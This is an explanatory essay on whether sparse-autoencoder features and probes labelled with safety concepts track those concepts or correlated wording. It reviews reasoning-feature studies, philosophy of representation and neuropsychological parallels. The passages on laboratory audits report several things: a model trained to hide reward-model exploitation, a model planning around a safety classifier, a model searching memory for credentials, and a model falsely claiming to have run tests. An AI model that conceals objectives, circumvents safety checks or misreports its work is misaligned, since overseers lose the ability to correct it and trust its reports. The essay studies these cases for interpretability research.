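# How to tell whether a model feature tracks a safety concept or something correlated with it

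## What does a label such as "harmful intent" claim about a feature?

A large language model is a neural network that processes text by turning it into long lists of numbers. Some patterns in these numbers appear regularly when the text has a certain property, and researchers give these patterns names such as "sycophancy", "deception" or "harmful intent". The pattern is a *feature*, its name is a *label*, and the property the label names is the *target concept*. A label can be wrong even when the pattern is real. Texts that express harmful intent also tend to contain alarming words and to concern a small range of topics. On ordinary text, a feature that follows one of these *correlates* will look much like a feature that follows the intent. Neuropsychologists have long had a similar argument about whether a patient who can no longer name animals has lost knowledge of living things or merely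 fails on the harder items in the test.

### Activations, directions and features

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and after every layer the model has a list of numbers for that token, often several thousand of them. This list is the *activation*. An activation with *d* numbers is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and a *direction* is a line through that space, also written as *d* numbers. Multiplying the activation and the direction entry by entry and adding the products gives the activation's position along the line.

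Much of this research assumes that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from this assumption and adds a second, superposition, which holds that a network fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. Because the angles are not exact, neighbouring directions can interfere with each other, which is one ordinary way for a feature to respond to things outside its label.

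Researchers who know which concept they want can collect texts with and without it and record the model's activations. Subtracting the average activation of one group from that of the other gives a *difference-in-means direction*. Alternatively, they can train a *probe*, a simple classifier, usually linear, to predict the concept from the activations. In both cases, they choose the label before they find the direction, and their choice of texts determines what the direction contains. Suppose, to simplify, that harm adds a vector *a* to the activation and alarming words add a vector *b*. If alarming words occur in 90% of the harmful texts and 10% of the harmless ones, the subtraction gives *a* + 0.8*b*. The "harm" direction then includes most of the wording vector, and the subtraction alone doesn't show which part comes from harm and which from wording.

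A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network trained, without labels, to copy a model's activations through a very wide middle layer. Each unit in that layer computes a weighted sum of the activation's values and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network then rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed direction per active unit, scaled by that unit's output. Training penalises both errors in the copy and the total activity of the units, so most units stay at zero on any given token. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million units. On average, fewer than 300 units were active on a token, and the copies accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

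Each unit is a feature, but not necessarily an interpretable one. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call a feature interpretable only if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, meaning something a person can describe in words. They also review a comparison on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, where classifiers built on SAE units did no better than classifiers built directly on the activations. They conclude that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody had specified. An auditor who does not know what to look for therefore has good reason to use one, but somebody then has to name the features it finds.

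### How a feature gets its name

To name SAE units, researchers run a large body of text through the model and the SAE, record how active each unit is at each token, and rank the passages by how strongly they activate it. Templeton and colleagues show passages from the top 20 for each feature they discuss. For one unit, almost every passage that activates it strongly mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, so a reader can guess the label immediately.

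Nobody can read passages for millions of units, so a language model usually guesses what each unit represents. In the basic procedure described by Peng and colleagues, researchers show the model texts on which the unit was highly active and texts on which it was not, then ask what the first group has in common. The answer becomes the label. To score the label, a language model marks which texts in a further set contain the named concept, and the researchers measure how well these marks agree with the unit's actual activity.

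Templeton and colleagues used a variant in which Claude 3 Opus read roughly 1,000 passages per feature, all of which activated the feature, and graded how well each fitted the proposed description. The fit was very good where the feature was strongly active and worse where it was weakly active. The bridge feature, for instance, was faintly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers list several possible reasons, including that weak activity expresses low confidence, that the SAE separates features imperfectly, and that the label is slightly off. Their grades measure specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature is active. They had more difficulty measuring sensitivity, which is whether the feature is active when the concept is present.

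Both measures depend on which texts the researchers sample. Wherever a concept and its correlate go together, a description of the one will score almost as well as a description of the other, and the procedure compares the two only if someone has thought of both. (More recent tests of SAE labels insert a few telltale words into unrelated text and check whether the feature responds.)

A newer method, the *natural language autoencoder*, writes a new description for each activation instead of using fixed labels. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains that one language model turns an activation into text and a second turns the text back into an activation. Developers train the two models so that the reconstructed activation matches the original. The text must therefore carry information about the activation, but it need not be true. The descriptions contain verifiably false claims about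 the input, at a rate that does not fall with training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports the inventors' warning that nothing in the training objective forces the descriptions to be faithful.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measures the gap. In each of 40 conversations, a monitor model scored the true description of an activation against eight false ones. When the false descriptions belonged to other activations, the true one scored higher in all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent alternatives with one, two or four claims falsified, it scored higher in only 56 to 64% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. A description can therefore identify the right activation among others but give little help in determining whether that activation concerns harm or merely alarming language.

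### Detecting, representing, using

A reader can interpret the label "harmful intent" on a feature in at least three ways. The weakest interpretation is that the feature *detects* harmful intent, meaning that its value tends to be high when harmful intent is present and low when it is absent. Whether this is true depends on the set of texts as well as the feature. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores above a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect).

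A stronger reading is that the model *represents* harmful intent with this feature, so the feature stands for harmful intent even when it activates by mistake. Another reading is that the model *uses* the feature, meaning that later layers take it as input and the model's behaviour, such as a refusal, depends on it.

A feature can be a detector without being either of the other things. A probe can extract information from an activation even if the rest of the model never uses that information. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers have taken good probe scores as evidence of the quality, readability or extractability of information, but that what one can conclude from a good score is "less obvious".

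A model can also use a feature that doesn't represent the concept in its label. If a model refuses requests because of their vocabulary, strengthening a vocabulary feature will produce refusals, and an experimenter who had labelled that feature "harmful intent" will see the effect they expected. Templeton and colleagues treated the presence of a concept and its influence on behaviour as separate claims, each needing its own evidence. They also warned against reading much into the existence of a feature for lying, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

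### Why examples do not settle what a detector is about

A long tradition in philosophy holds that a state represents something by carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects this view with probing, since a successful probe would then be relevant evidence of representation. But as the philosopher Fred Dretske used the phrase, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. Representations differ from this kind of information because they can be false.

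Jerry Fodor illustrated the consequence with an example. Suppose that a person's mental symbol for horses also occurs when she sees a cow on a dark night. We would naturally say that she has made a mistake. But if correlation fixes meaning, the symbol means "horse, or cow on a dark night", because that condition matches its occurrences perfectly, and she has made no mistake. Any error can be redescribed in this way as the correct detection of something broader, a difficulty known as the *disjunction problem*.

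A feature in a language model can be redescribed in the same way. Suppose it is active on requests for help with an assault, and also on a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process. One researcher might call it a harmful-intent feature with some false alarms, while another calls it a feature for harmful intent or violent vocabulary, with no false alarms. They could agree about every one of ten thousand examples and still describe the feature differently.

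Dretske himself appealed to a learning period, in which a state comes to mean whatever it carries information about while the organism is learning to use it. Later departures count as errors. This helps little with models, because harm and alarming words are already correlated in the text they learn from. Fodor proposed an asymmetry instead. A symbol can mean "horse" even if cows sometimes trigger it, provided that cows trigger it only because horses do and horses would still trigger it if cows did not. The corresponding question for a feature is whether it would still follow harm if harm and alarming words were no longer correlated. Experimenters cannot rerun a model's whole history to find out, but they can at least build texts in which one appears without the other.

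The philosopher Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned this literature into conditions that an experimenter can test. She divides a model into an upstream part, which produces an activation, and a downstream part, which turns the activation into an output. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three conditions:

- *Information*: the pattern bears information about the property.
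- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to get the property wrong.

Harding gives the example of a model that judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if an activation can be wrong about a part of speech. Harding counts an activation as wrong when it leads the downstream part of the model to treat the input as having a property it lacks. The rest of the model therefore provides a standard of error that a list of examples cannot. But if the downstream machinery for refusals itself responds to vocabulary, the same question arises about that machinery. Harding presents the conditions as building blocks for a theory, without claiming that they are strictly necessary and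 sufficient.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain success or failure. It also objects that criteria tied to one task make claims about representation less general. The first objection may be right about theories of representation, but the condition is worth keeping for labels, because a researcher who cannot describe a text that the feature would misrepresent has not yet said what the feature is about. The second objection identifies a real risk. Because "harmful intent" names no task, readers will assume that the label holds everywhere, even though the evidence for it always comes from a particular set of texts.

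### A worked example with 1,000 requests

In an ordinary set of 1,000 requests, half of them harmful, alarming words might occur in 450 of the 500 harmful requests and 50 of the 500 harmless ones. A second set of 1,000 could have 250 harmful and 250 harmless requests with alarming words, and the same numbers without them. In this *crossed design*, wording no longer predicts harm.

We can apply both tests to three hypothetical detectors. The word detector responds only to alarming words. The harm detector responds to harm and errs on 10% of requests, whatever their wording. The third, which illustrates the disjunction problem, responds to anything that is harmful or alarmingly worded.

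| Kind of request | Ordinary set | Crossed set | Word detector | Harm detector | Harm-or-words detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | 450 | 250 | all right | 90% right | all right |
| Harmful, no alarming words | 50 | 250 | all wrong | 90% right | all right |
| Harmless, alarming words | 50 | 250 | all wrong | 90% right | all wrong |
| Harmless, no alarming words | 450 | 250 | all right | 90% right | all right |
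| **Score on the ordinary set** | | | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| **Score on the crossed set** | | | 50% | 90% | 75% |

On the ordinary set, the word detector and the harm detector each get 900 requests right (450 + 450 for the word detector), and the disjunctive detector does better than both. On the crossed set, the word detector gets only 500 right (250 + 250), which is chance level, while the harm detector still gets 900 right.

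The labelling procedure described above would probably go wrong on the word detector. The detector is active on 500 requests in the ordinary set, of which 450 are harmful. A random sample of 20 of these 500 will include 18 harmful requests on average, and about one sample in eight will include only harmful requests. "Harmful requests" is a natural summary of such a sample, and it predicts the detector's activity with 90% accuracy. "Requests with alarming words" would predict it perfectly, but that description is scored only if someone proposes it.

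The ordinary set can still distinguish the two detectors, through the 100 requests where harm and wording don't match. The word detector gets all of them wrong, and the harm detector gets 90 right. These requests have little effect on average accuracy because they are only 100 of the 1,000. A researcher who has recorded the correlate can therefore sometimes expose a bad label without new data, by reporting accuracy separately for each combination of harm and the correlate instead of one average. A crossed set separates harm only from the correlates that its builders thought to cross. If every harmful request in it concerned weapons and no harmless one did, a weapons detector would score 100%.

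### What laboratories rest on labelled features

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported safety-related features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including features for security holes in code, deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and dangerous content such as making bioweapons. They called the work very preliminary, and no decision about the model depended on the features' labels.

A year later, researchers used labelled features in a practice audit. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit invented flaws in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then looked for the hidden objective. In the fastest success, which took 90 minutes, one researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", inspected the active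 SAE features, and after almost 200 of them found one whose top examples were the planted documents about reward-model bias. The exact label mattered little in this case because the feature led to documents that a person could read.

Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary semantic search, using the same sentence and a small separate model, ranked one of the planted documents 20th. This search has no access to the audited model, so it cannot reveal anything the model conceals. They concede that the feature might have been picking up surface similarity, such as talk about AI behaviour. But features for reward-model bias could also be found from transcripts that merely showed the odd behaviour, such as chocolate in an unsuitable recipe, where semantic search generally failed. One of these features was active on 96% of the control tokens that mark the assistant's turn. This counts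 against the simplest surface-similarity explanation, but it doesn't establish exactly what the feature represents.

By 2026, researchers were drawing larger conclusions from feature labels. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, published in April, examines incidents in which earlier versions of the model overstepped. In one, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Features that the researchers associate with evasion, secrecy and policy violation became active, although the text the model was writing mentioned none of these. The features were therefore not just responding to the words being written, but they could still have been responding to the context, because activations also carry information from earlier text and the model had just acknowledged that the classifier was right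 to object. The card's detailed discussion says that the features track the circumvention of a check but do not show that the model "thinks circumvention is wrong". A summary passage goes further and treats active features for concealment and manipulation as evidence that the model was "aware" that its actions were deceptive. This is a stronger claim than that the features detect deception, or even that they represent it.

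Anthropic's researchers also intervened on a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code", in an episode where the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Adding the feature's direction to the activations (*steering*) strongly suppressed the search, often because the model refused. A reader who knew only the label might well have predicted that steering would encourage the search. Anthropic interprets the feature as encoding both the risky act and a negative connotation, in which case the label describes only the act.

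Anthropic has continued to describe its models as aware. In June 2026 it wrote that interpretability analyses indicate Claude Mythos 5 is aware that certain destructive actions are transgressive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, relies on natural language autoencoders to analyze model internals. In one example, an early version of the model claimed to have done test runs of a game strategy, although it could not run code in that session. According to the autoencoder's text for those tokens, the model "never actually ran it", and Anthropic labels the case "fabrication awareness". Anyone can confirm from the transcript that the model never ran it. It is harder to establish whether the activation contained that knowledge, because the program that writes the descriptions is a language model and may have inferred the missing run from other traces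 of the session.

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem with patients who have brain damage. They have brain scans and case histories, but they infer which ability a patient has lost largely from test scores. A *deficit* is performance on a task clearly below that of comparable healthy people. A *dissociation* is a deficit on one task alongside normal, or much better, performance on another. For example, a patient might name most pictures of tools but few pictures of animals. This could be a "loss of knowledge about living things", or it could be a mild general weakness that shows first on the animals because they are less familiar than the tools or their pictures are more intricate. To tell these apart, examiners usually use *matched items*, animals and tools chosen to be equal on such properties, and look for a second patient with the opposite pattern, which would make a *double dissociation*.

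## Can a feature tell reasoning from other text by a few words alone?

The most developed test of whether SAE labels describe a concept or something correlated with it concerns reasoning, not a safety concept. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Several groups had looked for the SAE units behind this behaviour by comparing each unit's activity on chains of thought with its activity on other text, and had labelled the units with the largest differences "reasoning features". But chains of thought are also full of words like "wait", "but" and "let", and a unit that responds only to "wait" would show the same difference. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such units respond to the reasoning or to these words.

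### Three criteria and 100 candidates

Ma and colleagues count a unit as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- *Reasoning specificity*: the unit activates reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
- *Non-spurious correlation*: it does not activate on text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
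- *Semantic invariance*: its activity stays stable when someone rewrites the reasoning in other words or another style without changing the logic.

Comparing two bodies of text tests only specificity. Testing the other two criteria requires examples that use the usual wording without the concept and examples that express the concept without the usual wording. Both kinds are rare in ordinary text.

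For reasoning text, the researchers used a set of 1,000 hard mathematics problems with worked solutions written by language models, and a set of about 6,000 general questions with written-out reasoning. Ordinary text came from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and articles. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens (roughly 50 words), and recorded each unit's highest activity in each text. Then they ranked the units by Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations:

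*d* = (average on reasoning text − average on ordinary text) / pooled standard deviation

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The 100 highest-ranked units became candidates if they had a *d* of at least 0.3, an AUC of at least 0.6 and a difference that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of units tested.

The study repeated this in 22 configurations. The 14 main ones covered three layers in each of two Google Gemma 3 models and one layer in a DeepSeek model, with both sets of reasoning text used for every layer. Six more covered three older models, and two repeated one configuration with other ranking measures. In the main configurations, the candidates' average *d* ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so they were good reasoning features by the standard of the earlier work.

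The candidate lists give some reason to doubt that the units track reasoning in general. Units that did should have ranked high on both the mathematics set and the general set, but for the Gemma 3 models the two lists had only 11 to 32 of each 100 units in common.

### Adding three words to ordinary text

To test for spurious correlation, Ma and colleagues found the tokens in the reasoning text that most activated each candidate and inserted a few of them into ordinary passages. In the simplest of the eight versions, they took three of the candidate's top ten tokens and put them at the front, scattered them through the passage, or replaced random words with them. Other versions inserted two- or three-token phrases, or kept the words that usually came before a token. For each version, they compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones, again using Cohen's *d*. They then classified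 the candidate by its largest effect across the versions.

The thresholds were as follows, with the totals for the 14 main runs. A unit selected in more than one run counts each time.

| Class | Rise in activity after injection | Candidates (of 1,400) |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | *d* of 0.8 or more, *p* < 0.01 | 614 (44%) |
| Partially token-driven | *d* from 0.5 to 0.8, *p* < 0.01 | 167 (12%) |
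| Weakly token-driven | *d* from 0.2 to 0.5, *p* < 0.05 | 255 (18%) |
| Context-dependent | *d* below 0.2, or not significant | 364 (26%) |

In the 14 main runs, injected tokens activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate features, counting the first three classes together. Across all 22 runs, the study's tables give a range of 43% to 96%.

The label "activated" overstates the effect in the weakest of these classes. The small effects are probably real, because with 500 passages on each side, chance would almost never produce a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, even in the best of eight attempts. But a feature that simply detects particular words should show a large effect, and only 23% to 66% of candidates did in the main runs. In the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, only 1% or 2% did. Reliance on single words evidently varies a great deal between models, or between the SAEs trained on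 them.

Measuring the size of the activity gives a similar result. Among the 14 main runs, the one where the most candidates resisted injection (55 of 100) had an average activity of 417 on ordinary text, 550 after injection and 558 on real reasoning. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so inserting the words raised the median only about a third of the way to its level on real reasoning.

Injection shows that a few words are enough to raise a unit's activity, but not that the unit responds only to those words. A unit that represents reasoning might still rise a little at a stray "therefore", because the word is some evidence of an argument. On Harding's account, described above, that rise could be a misrepresentation rather than proof that the unit has a different meaning. This defence works for a rise of 0.2 standard deviations, but is much less convincing for the 614 cases where three or four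 tokens in a passage of 64 had a large effect.

### The search for counterexamples

That left 364 context-dependent candidates. The researchers examined up to 20 per run, 248 in total, with the help of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. For each unit, they gave Gemini the most activating tokens, several reasoning texts on which the unit was strongly active, and the unit's activity at every token. Gemini then worked in rounds:

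1. It proposed a hypothesis about the pattern of language to which the unit responds.
2. It wrote five texts that contained the pattern but, in its judgement, no reasoning. A text counted as a false positive if the unit's activity exceeded half its maximum on the reasoning samples.
3. It wrote five paraphrases of reasoning texts that had strongly activated the unit, keeping the content and changing the wording. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if activity stayed below a tenth of the threshold for false positives, which is 5% of the maximum.

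The search stopped after three successes of each kind or after ten rounds. Gemini's final classification counted none of the 248 units as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236 of them. It also rejected all 117 units examined in the three older models. The paper reports that 75% of searches finished within two rounds, but this figure covers only 153 of the 248 units.

One unit in Gemma 3 4B was active on worked arithmetic, such as a problem about sharing nine cookies among three friends. In Gemini's tests, it was equally active on "First, I need to wipe the table", and inactive on a version of the cookie problem that began with the calculation. The best description of this unit is therefore that it responds to the phrase "First, I need to".

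Other counterexamples are less convincing. Gemini described one unit as detecting first-person planning, and in a supposedly non-reasoning text for that unit, the speaker works out whether the car's tyres need air by looking up the recommended pressure and then judging which tyre looks low. Many people would call that practical reasoning. Some of the paraphrases have the opposite problem, because they leave out the reasoning in the source text. One source text describes a writer considering which areas of AI research to mention, but its paraphrase only reports that generative AI is advancing rapidly. If reasoning means the process of working something out, a reasoning feature should be less active on the paraphrase.

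This matters because a language model, Gemini, both wrote the texts and judged whether they contained reasoning. The activity measurements are objective, but they count as errors only if Gemini classified the text correctly. The researchers published the interpretations and counterexamples for one full run, so readers can check cases like these.

The criteria are also strict. Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample and needed three, so a unit could fail even if it correctly identified nearly all the reasoning text a model normally processes. The study does not estimate how often each unit errs on a fixed set of crossed texts, which someone relying on the label would want to know. It also does not apply the same procedure to a unit whose meaning is well established, so how often a correct label would pass is unknown.

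The way the study selected features limits what its negative result covers. Ordinary text contains some reasoning too, so a feature that tracked reasoning everywhere would also be active on parts of the Pile, and would rank below a feature for phrases found only in chains of thought. Passages of 64 tokens can also hold a stock opening phrase but little of an extended argument. The study is therefore strong evidence against this way of finding and naming reasoning features, but much weaker evidence that no such features exist. Ma and colleagues reach roughly the same conclusion, and recommend treating a difference between two bodies of text as a hypothesis.

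### A steering result that is not minimal

The researchers also ran a small steering experiment on Gemma 3 12B. They took the three highest-ranked candidates from one run and added each candidate's direction to the activations, scaled to twice that candidate's highest observed activity. They then measured accuracy on AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

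| Test | No steering | Steered with unit 1053 | Steered with unit 0 | Steered with unit 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

The paper's abstract describes these as "minimal changes", which fits only unit 578. Steering with unit 1053 cut the model's accuracy on GPQA by nearly two thirds, to well below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so the steered model may often have failed to produce a usable answer. Steering with unit 0 cut the number of correct answers on AIME from eight to three. The paper's later description, "minimal changes or degradations", is more accurate.

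These losses do not show that the label is correct. A push of that size could disrupt the model whatever the unit represents, and the experiment did not compare it with a push of the same strength in a random direction. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) leaves a similar ambiguity. Suppressing units associated with reasoning also sharply reduced mathematical typesetting and left almost no final answers in the required box. The paper interprets this to mean that the same units encode reasoning and the structure of formal output. But the output also became repetitive, so general damage to the model could explain some of the effect.

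### Why a sparse code might keep the cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect this kind of failure. Suppose that a model's activation on a piece of reasoning is

**h** = *a***v**₁ + *b***g**

Here **v**₁ is a direction shared by nearly all reasoning texts, such as the one produced by the word "wait", and *a* is its strength. The vector **g** represents everything that differs between reasoning texts, including phrasing and the division into steps. It varies randomly and evenly over *k* − 1 further directions, orthogonal to each other and to **v**₁. Its expected squared length is 1 for any *k*, and *b* scales its contribution.

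An idealised SAE now has to describe **h** with a list of unit activities **z**. It already has one unit for each of the *k* directions, which form the matrix **W**, and it chooses **z** to minimise

‖**h** − **Wz**‖² + *λ*‖**z**‖₁

The first term is the copying error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the total size of the activities multiplied by a constant *λ*. Because the directions are at right angles, we can work out the best value for each unit separately. The penalty moves every value towards zero by *λ*/2 and sets any value smaller than *λ*/2 to zero.

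The cue occupies a single direction, so it loses *λ*/2 once and keeps *a* − *λ*/2. The variation has to pay in every direction it uses. Its typical size in each is *b*/√(*k* − 1), which shrinks as the number of directions grows, until nearly all of it falls below the threshold. The theorem gives an upper limit on the expected squared length that survives:

*b*² · √(2/π) · e^(−*u*²/2) / *u*, where *u* = *λ*√(*k* − 1) / (2*b*)

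For example, if *a* and *b* are both 1 and *λ* is 0.2, the code keeps 81% of the cue's squared length. It keeps about 15% of the variation's squared length if the variation covers 100 directions, and about 1% if it covers 400. These values are exact for the example, and the theorem's limit is looser. The researchers prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest activities and set the rest to zero.

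The argument shows how a unit could separate reasoning from other text and still miss most of what happens in reasoning, but it does not show that real SAEs do this. It assumes that the SAE has already found the right directions and leaves out how training finds them. More importantly, the mathematics does not require **v**₁ to be a word. If a model entered some stable internal state whenever it reasoned, that state would be the shared direction, and the sparse code would keep it. The theorem shows only that sparsity favours whatever is stable and concentrated, so the experiments have to establish that in reasoning text this is the wording and not the reasoning. Ma and colleagues describe the theory's value as motivational, which seems right.

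### When one unit holds only part of a concept

All of these tests examine single units, but representing a concept may take several. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, age, colour and the days of the week. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for such a concept lie along a curved surface instead of a single direction. Moving an activation along the surface from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly, so the shape affects the model's behaviour.

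An SAE can describe such a surface with a small group of units that are active together, or with many units that each cover one patch of it. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs mix the two, with redundant units that overlap unevenly. Someone inspecting one of these units may find no meaning in it or give it a narrow label that misses the larger structure. If reasoning or harmful intent has such a shape, it is a mistake to search for a single unit that represents it.

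Researchers had already observed several ways in which units fail to match concepts. One is *feature splitting*, in which a larger SAE uses several narrower units to represent what a smaller SAE represents with one. For example, a smaller SAE might have a single unit for harmful requests, while a larger one has separate units for weapons, poisons and fraud. None of these would represent harm in general, although together they might cover it.

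*Feature absorption* makes a broad unit fail to activate on some of the texts it should cover. The standard example is a unit for words that begin with "s". If the SAE also has a unit for the word "short", that unit can carry the first-letter information too, which reduces total activity. The general unit then does not activate on "short", although it does on other words that begin with "s". Similarly, a general harm unit might not activate on requests about bombs because a more specific unit has absorbed them. An auditor who read only the texts that activate the general unit would not notice the omission.

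Splitting and absorption could also explain some of the false negatives in the reasoning study, since a different unit may have been active instead when Gemini changed the wording. They explain the false positives much less well, because dividing reasoning among several units would not make one of them strongly active on a sentence about wiping a table.

An SAE's units also depend on its *seed*, which determines the random numbers it starts from. Different seeds can lead to different units even when the model and data are the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model uses.

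In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a small older model, to see which units reappear when the seed changes. They counted a unit as reappearing if another SAE had a unit with nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical). On average, a unit reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This figure is not directly comparable with the 30%, because the models, SAE sizes and matching rules differ.

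Most units reappeared in either nearly all runs or almost none. Automatic labels mentioned fragments of words for 39% of the unstable units and 11% of the stable ones. Removing the unstable units did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions. As a group, though, the unstable units occupied much the same region of activation space in every SAE, which suggests that each run divides a real structure differently.

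A unit's label deserves little weight if the unit disappears when training is repeated with a different seed, which is easy to check. Reappearing is weaker evidence that the label is right, because many of the units that reappear respond to single words or close synonyms. A detector for "wait", for example, could reappear in every run.

The amount of training data also matters. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on activations from 500 million tokens. For one design, only 2% of units closely matched a unit in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Scores for automatic labels did not improve steadily with more data, and were sometimes higher for small samples. In one loosely matched pair, the unit from the SAE trained on less data was labelled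 as being about medical topics, particularly cancer, and the reference unit as being about mathematical expressions and code. An SAE can therefore have decent label scores long before its units stop changing with more data.

### Attempts at better labels

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives another reason to distrust a good label score. It compared trained SAEs with simple random baselines, and the baselines stayed competitive on four standard measures. On interpretability, the baselines scored 0.87 and the trained SAE 0.90. If a largely random dictionary can score nearly as well as a trained one, a good score is not enough to show that a label has captured something the model represents.

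SAEBench, a common test suite, includes a measure aimed at correlates. Its Spurious Correlation Removal score measures whether deleting a few units removes an unwanted correlation from a classifier while preserving the intended distinction. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the suite by repeating measurements on the same SAE, using synthetic SAEs with known answers, and checking whether scores could distinguish stages of training. The spurious-correlation measure failed more than one of these checks, and Chanin advises against using it at its standard settings.

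Testing labels on harder negatives can improve them. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) observe in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatic labels tend to be too broad. They look for *close negatives*, sentences similar to those that activate a unit, and use them to falsify and revise its label. For a unit labelled "harmful requests", a harmless question about a crime novel is a more useful negative than a random recipe, because it shares vocabulary with harmful requests, while almost any label would exclude the recipe. The search depends on how well it measures similarity, and it will miss a correlate that the close negatives don't share.

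*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) labels units without example texts, which avoids the problem that a sample of texts on which a unit is active may all share a correlate. The method inserts the direction that a unit contributes to the reconstruction into a language model whose later layers have been trained to describe such directions in words. It works on units outside its training set and on separately trained SAEs. However, the direction alone does not determine when the unit becomes active, so the description still needs to be tested on texts.

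*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the SAE rather than the feature's label. A standard SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation of one token at a time, which encourages it to record spelling and formatting. The paper's *chunk-level* SAEs work on the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. The Mean-Chunk version reconstructs that average, while the Cross-Chunk version predicts the average of a neighbouring passage, which should favour information that the two passages share despite different wording.

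They drew 1,000 units at random from each SAE. For each unit, they gave a language model ten texts, from ten different documents, on which the unit was strongly active. A unit passed if one coherent concept best explained at least six of the texts and no surface rule could explain the pattern. Surface rules included exact words, fixed phrases, names, punctuation and local grammar. The judge did not know which SAE a unit came from. In Mean-Chunk, 34.8% of units passed, compared with 17.2% in a standard token-level SAE.

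Asking whether a surface rule would suffice is better than asking what the texts have in common, because it makes the judge consider the rival description. But about two thirds of the units in the best SAE still failed. The census also covers only one type of correlate. A unit for weapons could pass as a coherent concept and still be a poor basis for the label "harmful intent". The judge reads only texts on which the unit is active, so it cannot tell whether the unit stays inactive on other texts that express the same concept.

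A separate experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to a crossed design. They chose five relations, including planning, induction and *backtracking*, or revising an earlier choice after meeting an obstacle. For each relation, they selected one unit per SAE and set a cutoff that at most 5% of ordinary documents exceeded. A language model then rewrote 100 held-out passages in two versions. One kept the relation but removed its usual wording, and the other kept telltale words but removed the relation. Mean-Chunk's unit detected 66% of the backtracking passages without the usual wording, while the units from two token-level SAEs detected under 5%.

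The comparison favours the new method in one respect, because the test passages were designed around the words on which the two token-level SAEs had been most active. Passages that kept only the cues had to include those words, and the rewrites without cues had to avoid them. The researchers did not build an equivalent test around whatever correlates the chunk-level units might follow, such as the style in which a language model writes about changes of plan. Wang and colleagues average the share of cue-free passages detected with the share of cue-only passages rejected, so a detector that never responds would score 50%. Three versions of a combined chunk-level SAE scored between 59% and 64%, and the standard token-level SAE scored 47%.

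## Were deficits for living things caused by harder test items?

Researchers who doubt a feature's label can write new texts that express the concept without its usual wording. Neuropsychologists have less freedom because they can't change a camel's shape, its name or how much people know about camels. This has kept their dispute over whether harder test items caused the deficits for living things going since the 1980s.

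### JBR and three other patients

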